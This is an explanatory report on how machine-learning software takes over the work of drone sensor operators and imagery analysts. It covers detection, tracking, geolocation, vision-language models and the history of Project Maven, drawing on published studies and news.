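# Replacing human sensor operators with machine learning in uninhabited vehicles

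## What a sensor operator does and what software would take over

An uninhabited vehicle is an aircraft, boat, submersible or ground vehicle with nobody aboard, whether it is controlled remotely or runs by itself. Most exist to carry sensors. They send back or store video, infrared images, radar and sonar, and for most of their history people did nearly all the work of examining this data. A sensor operator points the vehicle's sensors and watches their output during the mission. An exploitation analyst, usually far from the vehicle, studies the feed and turns it into reports. Machine-learning software, which learns from labelled examples to recognise objects such as trucks and mines, now does part of this work. Armed forces have driven much of the development, the United States most visibly through Project Maven, which began in 2017 with drone video. People disagree about how far such software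 should replace operators and analysts, and the answer depends a good deal on which part of the job it would take over.

### The crew of an MQ-9 Reaper

The MQ-9 Reaper is an armed American surveillance aircraft with a wingspan of 20 metres. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet, a pilot flies it and commands the mission, while an enlisted crew member operates the sensors and guides the weapons. They sit side by side in a ground control station, usually in the United States, and connect to the aircraft by satellite. A separate crew near the runway handles take-off and landing. This arrangement is still in use. Singsit (2026), in *GA-ASI opens new RSO facility to support AFRICOM MQ-9A missions*, reported the opening of a site in North Dakota for flights over Africa. The arrangement may outlast the Reaper. Aviation Week's *The U.S. Air Force Wants Safety Through Numbers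 For MQ-9 Replacement* reports that the Air Force lost dozens of Reapers in Iran and wants a simpler, cheaper successor.

The sensor operator controls a turret that holds infrared and daylight cameras, a laser rangefinder and a laser for marking targets. The cameras produce full-motion video, which is continuous video normally stamped with position and time.

Several people besides the sensor operator watch the same video. *Flying the RPA Mission*, an Air Force account of a typical flight by Clausen, describes a mission intelligence coordinator who updates the crew on weather and threats while a group of imagery analysts elsewhere watches the live video. *The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation*, a 2012 study by the American research institute RAND, describes the analysts' usual shift as three or four people: at least one who watches the screen continuously, one who talks to the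 crew and the troops, and a supervisor. To keep one patrol going around the clock, allowing for shifts, leave and illness, the Air Force needed up to 192 people, including 13 sensor operators (ten for the mission itself and three for take-off and landing) and 30 video analysts.

The analyst assigned to watch the feed monitors only one screen. RAND found support for this practice in British experiments from the early 1970s, in which people watched staged prison footage for suspicious incidents. They caught every incident when watching one screen, 83–84 per cent when watching four or nine, and at most 64 per cent when watching sixteen.

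The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023) allows one qualified pilot to operate the aircraft alone, without a sensor operator, in non-critical phases of flight above 2,000 feet.

### The work, task by task

Suppose an infantry commander asks a Reaper crew whether anybody is burying a bomb beside a certain road at night. The sensor operator chooses the infrared camera, points it at the road and sets the zoom and focus. Zooming in shows more detail but less of the road, so the operator searches by sweeping the camera along it, stopping, zooming in, zooming out and sweeping again. People tend to do this unsystematically. *Introductory Review of Target Discrimination Criteria* (Donohue, 1991) summarises work by Herschel Self, who found that observers went over likely places again and again, avoided places they had dismissed, and sometimes forgot where they had looked. Some were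 consistently two to three times as fast as others.

Detection is noticing that something is there, such as a warm spot by the road. Recognition is determining its class, such as a person rather than a goat. Identification is determining its type, such as a soldier or a farmer, or occasionally which particular man it is. If he walks under some trees, the operator has to keep the camera on him and pick out the same man when he emerges. Tracking can last longer than an operator's shift. Reaper crews change over one seat at a time, after a briefing, so that somebody is always monitoring the aircraft.

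Somebody also has to interpret what people are doing, such as whether a man bending down with a long tool is planting a bomb or clearing a ditch. This judgement draws on much more than the picture. In February 2010, a drone crew in Nevada and video analysts in Florida watched three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. *Drone, Inc*, by the campaign group CorpWatch, reprints part of the transcript. When someone picked up an object where people had been praying, the watchers took it for a weapon. They also spoke of "definite tactical movement". American forces fired on the convoy and killed between 15 and 23 people. A military investigation later concluded that all the victims were villagers going about their business.

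The operator then reports what is there, where it is, how long it has been there, and how sure the crew is. On a Reaper, the report goes to the pilot beside the operator and to the supported troops, often through a chat room shared with the analysts. If these observations lead to a decision to strike, the sensor operator also guides the weapon.

The last task of a good operator is to warn the others when the picture is too poor to judge. Clausen writes that analysts looking at zoomed-in images can tell a woman holding a child from a man holding a gun. CorpWatch quotes Heather Linebaugh, a former Air Force imagery analyst, who was much less confident: "what if it's a shovel, and not a weapon?" Both can be right, since picture quality varies so much. According to CorpWatch, on the scale that analysts use to rate video, a 6 may be enough to find a person standing alone, a 7 to follow someone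 through a crowded market, and an 8 to tell a man from a woman or child. The first Predators, the Reaper's predecessors, carried cameras that rated 5.

### Smaller crews and other vehicles

On a small drone, one person may do all of the sensor operator's work while also flying the aircraft. The US Army once combined the two jobs. Its *Job Analysis* for drone crews lists piloting the aircraft, operating its sensor and making minor repairs to the airframe among the same soldier's duties. Such an operator may have no analyst supporting them, and has less attention for the sensor screen while flying.

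Nobody watches the sensor on a mine-hunting underwater vehicle during a traditional mission, because water blocks radio. The vehicle follows a planned route, records sonar images of the seabed and brings them back. *Advanced Autonomy for UUV-Based Synthetic Aperture Sonar* (Todd, Rodriguez-Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes how, in conventional practice, an expert then inspected every image by eye and marked the objects of interest, and the vehicle went out again to take better pictures of them. The planned route determined where the sensor pointed, and there was little need to follow targets because mines mostly stay in place.

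In search and rescue, a drone team looking for a lost walker mainly needs to search a large area quickly and detect anyone in it. Recognising that something is a person is usually enough to send rescuers, who can identify the person when they arrive. Interpreting the person's behaviour matters little unless they are waving.

### How much detail each task needs

Detection, recognition and identification require the picture to resolve different amounts of detail. John Johnson, who worked at a US Army laboratory in Virginia, measured these differences in 1958. His observers looked at military vehicles, a gun and a standing soldier through image intensifiers, which brighten a dim scene. According to Donohue, Johnson moved a target to the distance at which an observer could only just detect it. He then put a pattern of bars with the same contrast in the field of view and made the bars finer until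 the observer could barely separate them. The resolution required for detection was the number of these line pairs (one dark bar and one light) that fitted across the target's smallest dimension. He repeated this for the harder tasks, including orientation (seeing which way the object faces).

Johnson did not define his terms. Donohue takes definitions from Lucien Biberman: detection means that an object is present, recognition that the observer can tell its class (house, truck, man), and identification that the observer can describe it to the limit of his or her knowledge (motel, pickup truck, policeman). The results, now known as the Johnson criteria, include these:

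| Target, seen from the side | Detection | Orientation | Recognition | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.9 | 1.25 | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| M-48 tank | 0.75 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| Jeep | 1.2 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Standing soldier | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 8.0 |
| Average of all nine targets | 1.0 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 6.4 |

*Line pairs across the target's smallest dimension.*

In a digital picture a line pair needs two pixels, so detecting the soldier takes 3 pixels across his body, recognising him about 8 and identifying him 16. If he is half a metre wide, each pixel can cover no more than about 17 centimetres of the scene for detection, under 7 for recognition and about 3 for identification. The maximum distance shrinks in the same proportion. If the zoom stays fixed and the air is clear, a camera that just allows detection at 4 kilometres allows recognition at about 1.6 kilometres and identification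 at 750 metres.

"Just allows" means success half the time. Sjaardema, Smith and Birch (2015), in *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, treat each number as the resolution at which a group of observers has a 50 per cent chance of completing the task. Jansen, Humphrey and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, use the standard formula for other resolutions in planning drone patrols of a shipping yard. If *n* is the number of line pairs on the object and *n*₅₀ the number needed for even odds, the chance of success, given enough time to look, is

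*p* = (*n*/*n*₅₀)^*x* / (1 + (*n*/*n*₅₀)^*x*), where *x* = 2.7 + 0.7(*n*/*n*₅₀).

Doubling the resolution from the level at which observers succeed half the time raises the chance of success to about 94 per cent, and halving it lowers the chance to about 11 per cent. At the distance where observers recognise the soldier as a man half the time, the formula gives a 98 per cent chance of detecting him but only a 9 per cent chance of identifying him, so an operator can be almost certain that something is there without being able to identify it.

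These are rules of thumb. Johnson did not publish his raw readings or his observers' qualifications, and he did not account for the background. In one later experiment that Sjaardema and colleagues cite, detection required from 0.5 line pairs in a plain scene to 2.5 in a cluttered one. Johnson lowered the average for recognition from 4 to 3 in 1974. In *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance*, Vollmerhausen, Jacobs and Driggers (2004) called the criteria "fundamentally flawed" for many modern cameras and proposed a replacement measure. The ordering of the tasks has held up much better than the exact figures. The figures also all describe human observers, and a detector, the trained model that marks and labels objects in sensor data, may need more or less detail.

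### Misses, false alarms and dependence

A sensor operator, whether human or software, can miss something that is there or raise a false alarm about something that isn't. In the shipping yard described by Jansen and colleagues, ground sensors monitor for intruders, and a drone flies out to search when one of them reports a contact. A false alarm wastes a flight. A miss goes unnoticed at the time, because no drone takes off and the intruder walks on. For any given sensor, a setting strict enough to prevent most false alarms also misses more intruders, so reducing both errors requires a better sensor.

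Neither error does much harm while someone else can catch it. In this report, a commander depends on software when an error in its output would change the commander's decision and no other source would reveal the error. Suppose a commander sends a convoy down a road because software searched video of it and found no vehicles. The commander is using the software without depending on it if scouts are also watching the road, but depends on it if nobody else has looked, whether or not anyone decided to rely on it alone.

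### Four degrees of replacement

The mildest degree of replacement is software that sorts through the recorded data after a mission and picks out the parts worth a person's time. Todd and colleagues write that in mine-hunting this narrows the expert's search from the whole dataset to a set of candidate objects. The software takes over most of the searching and the first round of detection, and some of the recognition if it also throws out objects that look harmless. A person still does the identification, interpretation and reporting.

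Software can also alert a person who is watching live by drawing a box around a vehicle in the video, perhaps with a label. This removes none of the operator's tasks. The operator still watches the whole picture, shares search, detection and recognition with the program, and can notice what it missed. In 2012, RAND considered a more ambitious version, in which software would monitor the video and analysts would look only at the segments it flagged, but judged the technology unready. In that version, the software takes over the search, and the analysts judge every alert but don't see anything the software fails to flag.

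At the next degree of automation, software reports what it finds without a person looking at the picture. The recipient gets, for example, a message or map symbol showing a truck at a certain place and time. The software handles search, detection, recognition, following and reporting. It may also attempt identification and the reading of behaviour; if it does not, the recipient has to do without them or ask for the picture. The software also has to provide any warning that a picture is too poor to judge, so the recipient gets no such warning unless someone has built it in. A person may still choose where the sensor points.

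When software acts on what it reports, it takes over that choice too. After a detection, it turns the camera, changes the vehicle's route or sends a second vehicle to look, which engineers call cueing. Todd and colleagues, at a US Navy laboratory, put recognition software on board an underwater vehicle and connected it to the program that plans the vehicle's tasks. Detecting a new object on the seabed could then start a new task while the vehicle was still at sea, which could make the second trip unnecessary. *Getting to the Bottom of the Navies' Mine Warfare Challenges*, an article in the trade publication MarineLink, describes onboard processing for the same purpose in Knifefish, a US Navy mine-hunting vehicle. A system can act on its own detections for some tasks and leave other tasks to people. In the Navy laboratory's account, software can find an object and send the vehicle to it, but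 a person typically still has to identify exactly what the object is.

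## How software turns a sensor feed into detections, tracks and reports

The software goes through much the same steps between sensor and report whether it sorts recordings after a mission or steers the camera during one. For example, a drone might fly 1,000 metres above a truck on a country road. Its daylight camera points straight down and records 30 frames a second, each 1,920 pixels wide, with a field of view 60 degrees across. One pixel then covers about 60 centimetres of ground, so a truck 2.5 metres wide is about four pixels across. Four pixels make two line pairs, and by the Johnson criteria a person would usually notice the truck at that resolution but seldom recognise it as a truck.

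### Cleaning up the picture

Software first cleans up the raw frames by filtering out random speckle and haze, and steadies them by shifting each one to cancel the shaking of the aircraft. InternetUA's *Новий штучний інтелект для дронів відстежує до 16 цілей без допомоги оператора* (2026) describes Prism A-ISR, a product from the American company Teledyne FLIR that does this aboard the drone and also raises the resolution before looking for objects. The company says one processing cycle takes about 10 milliseconds, well under the 33 milliseconds between frames.

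A noise filter smooths out small differences between neighbouring pixels, so it can erase a truck that is only four pixels wide. Raising the resolution has the opposite risk, because the software fills in plausible detail that the camera never recorded.

A drone that sends its video to the ground has to compress it first, and encoders save data largely by discarding fine detail. In tests with remotely driven road vehicles, *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025) found that detectors missed more objects in video compressed with two standard formats, H.264 and H.265, than with the bulkier MJPEG, and that the loss was much greater with H.265 than with H.264. An encoder can instead prioritise small objects. The one in *Spend the Bits Where the Tiny Objects Are* (2026) matched another encoder's accuracy on tiny objects with 42 per cent fewer bits, but needed more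 bits to match its accuracy on objects of all sizes.

### Finding the truck in one frame

A detector takes a frame and outputs a list of boxes, each with a label such as "truck" and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes a common method. A neural network scores many overlapping regions of the frame for how likely each is to contain an object. Because several regions score highly for the same truck, the software keeps only the highest-scoring box wherever boxes overlap. This can remove the box for one of two trucks parked close together.

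Objects are harder to detect in aerial video than in ordinary photographs. From above, a truck has no visible wheels or windscreen and looks like little more than a rectangle. In *The Gap Is in the Geometry*, Angelidis, Psiris and colleagues (2026) pooled published tests and compared the same methods under easier and harder conditions. On one collection of drone traffic video, detectors at high altitude kept a median of 27 per cent of their low-altitude accuracy score, and a view from directly overhead kept 37 per cent of the score from the side. When the curators of another collection added labels for objects under 10 pixels to pictures they had already published, the score for small vehicles fell by 30 per cent and scores for other classes barely changed. In a set of pictures taken over the sea, however, detectors did best in the highest altitude band, where the viewing angle and the mix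 of objects were also different.

Comparing several frames helps software detect small moving objects. Bastani, He and colleagues (2021) noticed in *SkyQuery* that even people struggled to find pedestrians in a single overhead frame, and that detectors mistook street lights and fire hydrants for pedestrians. They gave their detector the current frame aligned with one from a moment before and one from much earlier. Anything that appeared in the same place in all three was probably not a pedestrian.

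### Training and labelling

The network learns to recognise trucks from labelled examples rather than hand-written rules. Developers collect images in which people have drawn a box around every truck, and the network produces its own boxes for each image. The training program measures how far these are from the labels and slightly adjusts the network's millions of internal numbers to reduce the difference. After many rounds, the network gives high scores to regions that resemble the labelled trucks and low scores to the rest.

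A confidence score of 0.8 means that the region looks a good deal like the trucks in the training images. It can be read as meaning that eight in ten such detections are right only if someone has checked the scores against results. Developers choose the lowest score to accept. *Semantics First, Pixels Later* (Xu, 2026) kept every detection scoring 0.3 or higher and left later steps to remove the mistakes.

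Labelling training images takes a lot of work. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (Chern, Groener and colleagues, 2020) describes how the defence company Lockheed Martin trained software to find fracking wells in satellite images. Labelling 12,214 wells took 404 hours, or about two minutes each. The team trained the software on 70 per cent of the images and kept 10 per cent for testing. It used the other 20 per cent to decide when to stop training, because a network that trains too long starts to memorise its examples.

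Video needs many more labels because the same object appears in many frames. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Smooth-Motion Assumptions*, labelled 1.7 million boxes in 42 drone videos. Software helped draw the first version, colleagues reviewed it, and the annotators then used a script to sample frames and tracks for errors. They started labelling an object when it first became fully visible, and kept labelling it behind obstacles for as long as they could infer its position. These rules affect what a detector learns from the labels. For example, it gets no credit for finding a truck that has only partly entered the picture.

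Governments now buy labels in bulk. Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025) reports that the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) awarded its Sequoia contract in September 2025 to Enabled Intelligence, a five-year-old company in Virginia. The contract is worth up to $708 million over up to seven years and supports the agency's part of Project Maven, among other programmes. The NGA describes it as its largest labelling effort to date.

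In 2026 the same company began offering labelled data from more than 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war in Ukraine. According to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’*, the labels cover aerial objects, vehicle types and activity on the ground, and approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries can use them. The chief executive, Peter Kant, said the footage is real and includes weather and terrain that simulations cannot reproduce. He did not disclose which drones recorded it, so buyers will find it harder to judge how closely it resembles video from their own cameras.

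The number of hours also overstates how much there is to learn from, because most frames are nearly identical to the ones before them. At 30 frames a second, 500,000 hours is 54 billion frames. Drawing one box in each by hand, at two minutes a box, would take almost two billion hours, so either the labels cover a small sample or software produced most of them.

Ukraine's government has its own collection of 5 million annotated battlefield frames, which Ukrainian companies can use to train models on a platform called Avengers Labs, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* that in August 2026 Britain became the first foreign partner to gain access. Russia's defence ministry has set up a similar service for its own drone developers,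 according to Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset*.

### Linking detections into a track

A tracker links the boxes from successive frames to work out whether a truck is the same one as before. It outputs tracks, each with an identity number, a position and a speed. It uses the truck's recent movement to predict where the truck should be in the next frame, then pairs that prediction with the box that fits best, sometimes comparing appearance as well. A box that fits no track starts a provisional track. If a track has no matching box, the tracker continues it along its predicted path for a few frames, which engineers call coasting, and deletes it if no matching box appears.

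Suppose the tracker deletes a track after three misses in a row, and the detector misses our truck in 10 per cent of frames. The misses tend to cluster, because the frames are a thirtieth of a second apart and whatever hid the truck in one, such as a branch or a patch of glare, is almost certainly still there in the next. The chance of missing the truck in any three consecutive frames is therefore higher than the 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, that it would be if the misses were independent. *Towards Causal Physical Error Discovery in Video Analytics Systems* (2024) gives an example from a fixed camera, in which the software undercounted a group of people much more often when they walked into a dark part of the scene.

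*Evidence of Absence* (2026) reports that a detector missed a vehicle in 4 per cent of clean frames and 97 per cent of frames with the heaviest artificial noise. Suppose our truck spends 6.5 per cent of its journey in conditions that bad, in long stretches, and the rest in the clear. The detector still misses it in 10 per cent of frames overall, but during a bad stretch the chance of three misses in a row is 0.97³, or 91 per cent. Averaged over the whole journey, that chance is about 6 per cent, roughly sixty times what it would be if misses were independent.

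Waiting longer before dropping a track does not help much either. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a tracker for cars that drops an object after nine consecutive misses. If misses were independent, a run of nine would occur for our truck about once in fourteen months of continuous video. But in the bad stretches, any nine consecutive frames have a 76 per cent chance of all being misses.

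Waiting to drop a track can also cause errors, because the truck may have turned off while the software keeps moving its track down the road. *Albireo* (2026), which describes a system for detecting objects in video on small computers, kept a track through two missed frames. Keeping it through five or eight lowered accuracy because old boxes stayed on the screen. In *Edge-Aware Thermal Infrared UAV Swarm Tracking* (2026), keeping a track through one missed frame worked best.

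Motro and Ghosh instead built persistence into the tracker's probability calculation. In one of their examples, a car's laser scanner failed to detect another vehicle for three time steps, probably because it was far away and black. A standard tracker that started with a 99.9 per cent probability that the vehicle existed, and assumed an independent 5 per cent chance of a miss at each step, would have lowered that probability to 11 per cent. When they allowed for objects becoming undetectable for a while, the figure was 87.5 per cent. The tracker was then much more likely to attach the next detection to the old track instead of starting a new one.

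When the drone turns, everything in the picture jumps sideways, and the truck may appear far from its predicted position. *JitTrack* (2026) identifies this as a frequent reason why trackers on agile drones match the wrong objects. Ye and colleagues deliberately flew their drone abruptly and ran 11 trackers on the videos, most of them using the same detector's boxes. The best tracker switched identities 256 times and the worst 6,452 times. After a switch, the software may report that it followed one truck for 40 minutes when it followed two trucks for 20 minutes each.

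The share of frames in which a system detects a target can be a poor guide to how long it holds a track. *Multi-UAV Tracking Evaluation Using 5G Uplink Signals* (2026) simulated a system that locates drones by radio. The system detected one of its three targets about 73 per cent of the time but held a track on it for only 13 per cent. It detected another about 54 per cent of the time and held a track on it for 18 per cent.

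### From pixel to map position

A commander needs the truck's position on a map, and the tracker gives only its position in the picture. For a camera that points straight down, Bastani and colleagues use simple trigonometry. If the drone is at height *h*, the picture is *W* pixels wide, the field of view is *F* degrees and the truck is *x* pixels from the centre, its distance from the point directly below the drone is

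*d* = *h* · *x* · tan(*F*/2) / (*W*/2).

A truck 480 pixels to the right of centre is therefore 289 metres to the right (1,000 × 480 × 0.577 / 960). Software adjusts this offset for the direction the drone is facing, then adds it to the drone's GPS position.

Most cameras look out at a slant, which magnifies the effect of any error in the angle. If our drone's camera points 30 degrees below the horizon, the centre of the picture is 1,732 metres away along flat ground. If the true angle is 29 degrees, the distance is 1,804 metres, and the report misplaces the truck by 72 metres. *Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations* (2025) adds that the software must match every frame to the drone's position and camera angle at the exact moment it was taken. With a camera turning at 10 degrees a second, a mismatch of a tenth of a second produces the same one-degree error.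 An error in the terrain model also shifts the reported position, by 87 metres if the ground under the truck is 50 metres higher than the model has it.

*ScalLoc* (2026), which locates a drone by matching its thermal images to a satellite map, was also more sensitive to errors in angle than in height. Height errors of up to 20 per cent lowered the share of accurate positions from 69 to 68 per cent, while tilt errors of up to 10 degrees lowered it to 63 per cent. Landmarks can correct some of these errors. Bastani and colleagues matched features such as road markings and chimneys across repeated flights and averaged the results.

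### Infrared, radar and sonar

An infrared camera records heat, so it works at night, and a truck with a warm engine stands out against a cool road. It doesn't show colour or painted markings, and contrast fades around dawn and dusk, when the truck and the ground can be at nearly the same temperature. Radar sends out radio waves and times the echoes, so it measures distance directly, and it works through cloud. The most detailed kind, synthetic aperture radar, builds a picture from echoes collected along the path of the vehicle carrying it. The pictures are grainy, metal corners look bright, and a moving truck can appear beside the road instead of on it. Sonar also times echoes, but uses sound. On the seabed, the acoustic shadow behind an object often shows its shape better than the echo does.

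The patterns a detector learns from daylight video are mostly absent from infrared and radar images, so each type of sensor needs its own labelled examples. Enabled Intelligence's library has separate collections for daylight, infrared and radar.

To combine sensors, software can place each one's detections on a common map and merge those that are close together into a single track, which then has more evidence behind it. The software may report one truck as two if the sensors' positions for it disagree too much, or two trucks as one if it merges detections too readily. Combining works best when the sensors fail in different circumstances. In the road-vehicle tests, adding video made up for some of the detections lost when laser-scanner data was compressed. Daylight and infrared cameras both fail when a truck drives under thick trees, so combining them helps less there.

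### Alerts and reports

By this stage the software has many tracks, most of them of no interest, and an alert rule selects a few to pass on. The simplest rule is a threshold on the confidence score. At the threshold Chern and colleagues chose for detecting fracking wells, the software found 90 per cent of the 1,312 wells in the test images, and 84 per cent of its detections were right. It therefore missed roughly 130 wells and raised roughly 225 false alarms.

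Rules can also describe behaviour. In Xu's system, the operator sends the drone a "mission card" that specifies what to look for and where. For instance, people count as converging if at least three tracks close the distances between them by 30 per cent or more and end up near one another. The drone then sends a record of about 25 bytes with the event's type, time and place and a confidence level, and sends another when the event ends.

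A report that reads "truck, 14:02, score 0.81", with a map position, leaves out nearly everything that was in the picture. Its recipient cannot tell that the truck was four pixels wide, or that the software had been predicting its position without new detections. The absence of a report is also ambiguous, since the road may be empty or cloud may be blocking the camera. Xu's drone sends a separate "withheld" record, with a reason, when the software lacks the data to apply a rule.

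Reports can travel a long way from the picture. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, Maven's detections go into several other military platforms.

### Questions in plain words

An ordinary detector can report only the classes in its training labels. A vision-language model takes an image and a plain-language question, such as "Is anyone unloading the truck?", and writes an answer. It can also describe what people appear to be doing, which is the part of an operator's job that detectors barely perform.

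Azimi, Farahani and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud, Edge, or Split?*, explain how a small vision-language model works. SmolVLM-256M, which has 256 million parameters, resizes the picture so that its longer side is 2,048 pixels and cuts it into tiles 512 pixels square. An image encoder condenses each tile into 64 "tokens", units that a language model can process alongside words. Each of these tokens represents an area of 64 by 64 pixels, of which our truck would fill little more than 1 per cent. The language model then writes its answer one token at a time.

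Such models handle aerial pictures unevenly. Angelidis and colleagues tested models on a benchmark of pictures from several drones, using a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for human performance. The median model scored 0.55 for recognising what was there and 0.11 for counting. Larger models were only slightly better, with a median gain of 3.4 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. Training on aerial examples helped more with some tasks. It raised one model's counting accuracy from 26 to 75 per cent, but its accuracy at judging the camera's orientation only from 26 to 33 per cent.

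Descriptions can also make a model's answers worse. Xu had a vision-language model write a caption for every two seconds of video, then had a language model answer questions from the captions. The language model did worse with the captions than with no information from the drone.

Vision-language models are slow and use a lot of energy per answer. On a Jetson, a small Nvidia computer for robots and drones, SmolVLM took 2.76 seconds and 26 joules to answer one question. In that time the camera records 83 frames, and a truck at 60 kilometres an hour travels 46 metres. The ordinary detector in *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) processed 24 frames a second on a Jetson at 11.4 watts, or about half a joule per frame. A sensible arrangement is to run the detector all the time and question the larger model only about what the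 detector finds, although the larger model then never examines what the detector missed.

SmolVLM is tiny by current standards. *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models as copilots* (2026) tested a model with 11 billion parameters on drone-grade hardware and concluded that models of this kind are too slow for autonomous flight unless they are compressed. Engineers can compress a model by storing its parameters less precisely, removing some of them, or training a smaller model to imitate it. *A Hierarchical Onboard Vision-Language-Navigation Framework for Aerial Robots in Complex Environments* (2026) lists these methods but describes stable control of a drone after heavy compression as an unsolved problem. Drones often can't carry a bigger computer instead. *VLA-AN* (2025) rejected Nvidia's more powerful Jetson Thor as too heavy for a small drone and used a board that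 added about 80 grams.

### Aboard the vehicle or on the ground

The alternative is to send the pictures to a larger computer, as Ukraine does on a large scale. In *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes software inside DELTA, the country's combat information system, that analyses video from drones and fixed cameras.

Azimi and colleagues compared the options for SmolVLM using speeds recorded on a mobile phone network. They also tried splitting the work, with the drone encoding the picture and a server running the language model.

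| Where the model runs | 2.1 Mbit/s | 43.5 Mbit/s | 65 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aboard the drone | 2.77 s | 2.73 s | 2.73 s |
| On a server | 3.87 s | 0.83 s | 0.77 s |
| Split between them | 3.59 s | 2.19 s | 2.17 s |

*Average time from picture to answer, by average speed of the link.*

The server was easily the fastest option over a good link, but not over a poor one. Splitting the work was never the fastest, but it cut the energy that the model drew from the drone's battery from 26 joules to 15. When there is no link, as with a mine-hunting vehicle under water or a drone whose radio the enemy is jamming, the software has to run on board.

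In Xu's experiment, software on a drone turned video into short event records. A language model that read only these records answered 74 per cent of questions about the video correctly, compared with 57 per cent without them. A detector on the ground needed video sent at about 800 times the data rate to support equally accurate answers. But most of these questions concerned people converging on a single sports ground. On new videos from other places, the model did no better with the records than without them. When Xu replaced the software's tracks with ones that people had drawn, answers based on the records were 13 percentage points more accurate than those based on compressed video, so the weakness was in detection and tracking rather than in sending short reports.

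Those results came from a computer that could keep up with the video. On a small Jetson, the same software processed 4.5 frames a second, and at the frame rate it could sustain, the share of events it caught fell from 69 to 28 per cent. In Xu's design, the drone sends event records first, then track positions, and uses any remaining capacity for still images, so a poor link first cuts off the images that would let a person check a report.

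## Three views: replace the operator, assist the operator, or do not depend on the software

A drone with a poor radio link may send its commander a line of text and no picture. Opinions on whether that is good enough fall into three broad groups. Some want software to do the watching, because human operators and analysts cannot keep up. Others want software to search and people to judge what it finds. Sceptics accept that commanders will use the software but argue that they should not depend on it. Hardly anyone applies one view to every task. One of the critics below, for example, condemns AI-aided bombing but favours letting attack drones guide themselves when the enemy jams their radios.

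People on every side argue from Project Maven, so its history comes first.

### Project Maven, 2017 to 2026

Maven began with Drew Cukor, a Marine Corps intelligence officer who disliked the tools he had taken to war. In Afghanistan in the months after 9/11, he had the names of al-Qaeda targets in Excel tables and their connections in PowerPoint diagrams, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book about the project. About fifteen years later, at the Pentagon, Cukor proposed using AI on drone video. A colleague paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified footage to put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. The result impressed Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, and he approved the project in April 2017.

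Cukor's team offered to clear a backlog of drone video. In The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026), Manson said that the military sometimes analysed as little as 4 per cent of the drone video it collected. That figure is the low end of a range, and nobody knows how much of the unanalysed video was worth watching.

The first software went to American special operations forces in Somalia at the end of 2017, and they soon disconnected it. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in the interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that they did so because the software marked everything it could and examined each frame separately, which made its markings flicker on and off. Maven then sent someone who understood video analysis to work beside the analysts and adjust the display. One question was whether to mark a person with a box or a solid blob, which could cover a weapon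 on the person's shoulder. Later, during a live raid, the software marked somebody hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed. This won over some doubters, although Kraus writes that more than half of Maven's detections were still wrong.

Google supplied some of the early algorithms. Its employees protested when they found out in 2018, and the company did not renew its contract, which ended in 2019. Cukor had meanwhile turned to Palantir, a data-analysis company, for a single screen that would show Maven's detections alongside other intelligence. Palantir's product became the Maven Smart System. The name "Maven" now covers both this platform and the detectors that feed it. The detectors find objects in video and satellite images. The platform displays those detections alongside other data and lets officers choose a target, pick a weapon and order the strike. In the Middle East command,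 it used 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice to crises abroad, first tried the platform in August 2020, without much success. In 2022 it used Maven from Germany to help Ukraine. The detectors had been trained on desert images and could not recognise tanks in snow, so the Americans collected new satellite images and had the companies quickly retrain the detectors. The corps passed what it called "points of interest", to avoid calling them targets, to the Ukrainians, sending 267 on its busiest day.

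NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System in 2025. On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Pentagon's system become a "program of record" by the end of September. According to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*, that status makes it about as permanent as an American military programme can be, with a dedicated line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year plan. The Pentagon had already raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the number of users had doubled since January. Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October.

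### What the productivity figures measure

Supporters often cite a comparison in *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, the 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps had about 20 people in its targeting cell, while the Iraq cell drew on more than 2,000 staff. Probasco's team interviewed people involved in the project and attended one development exercise.

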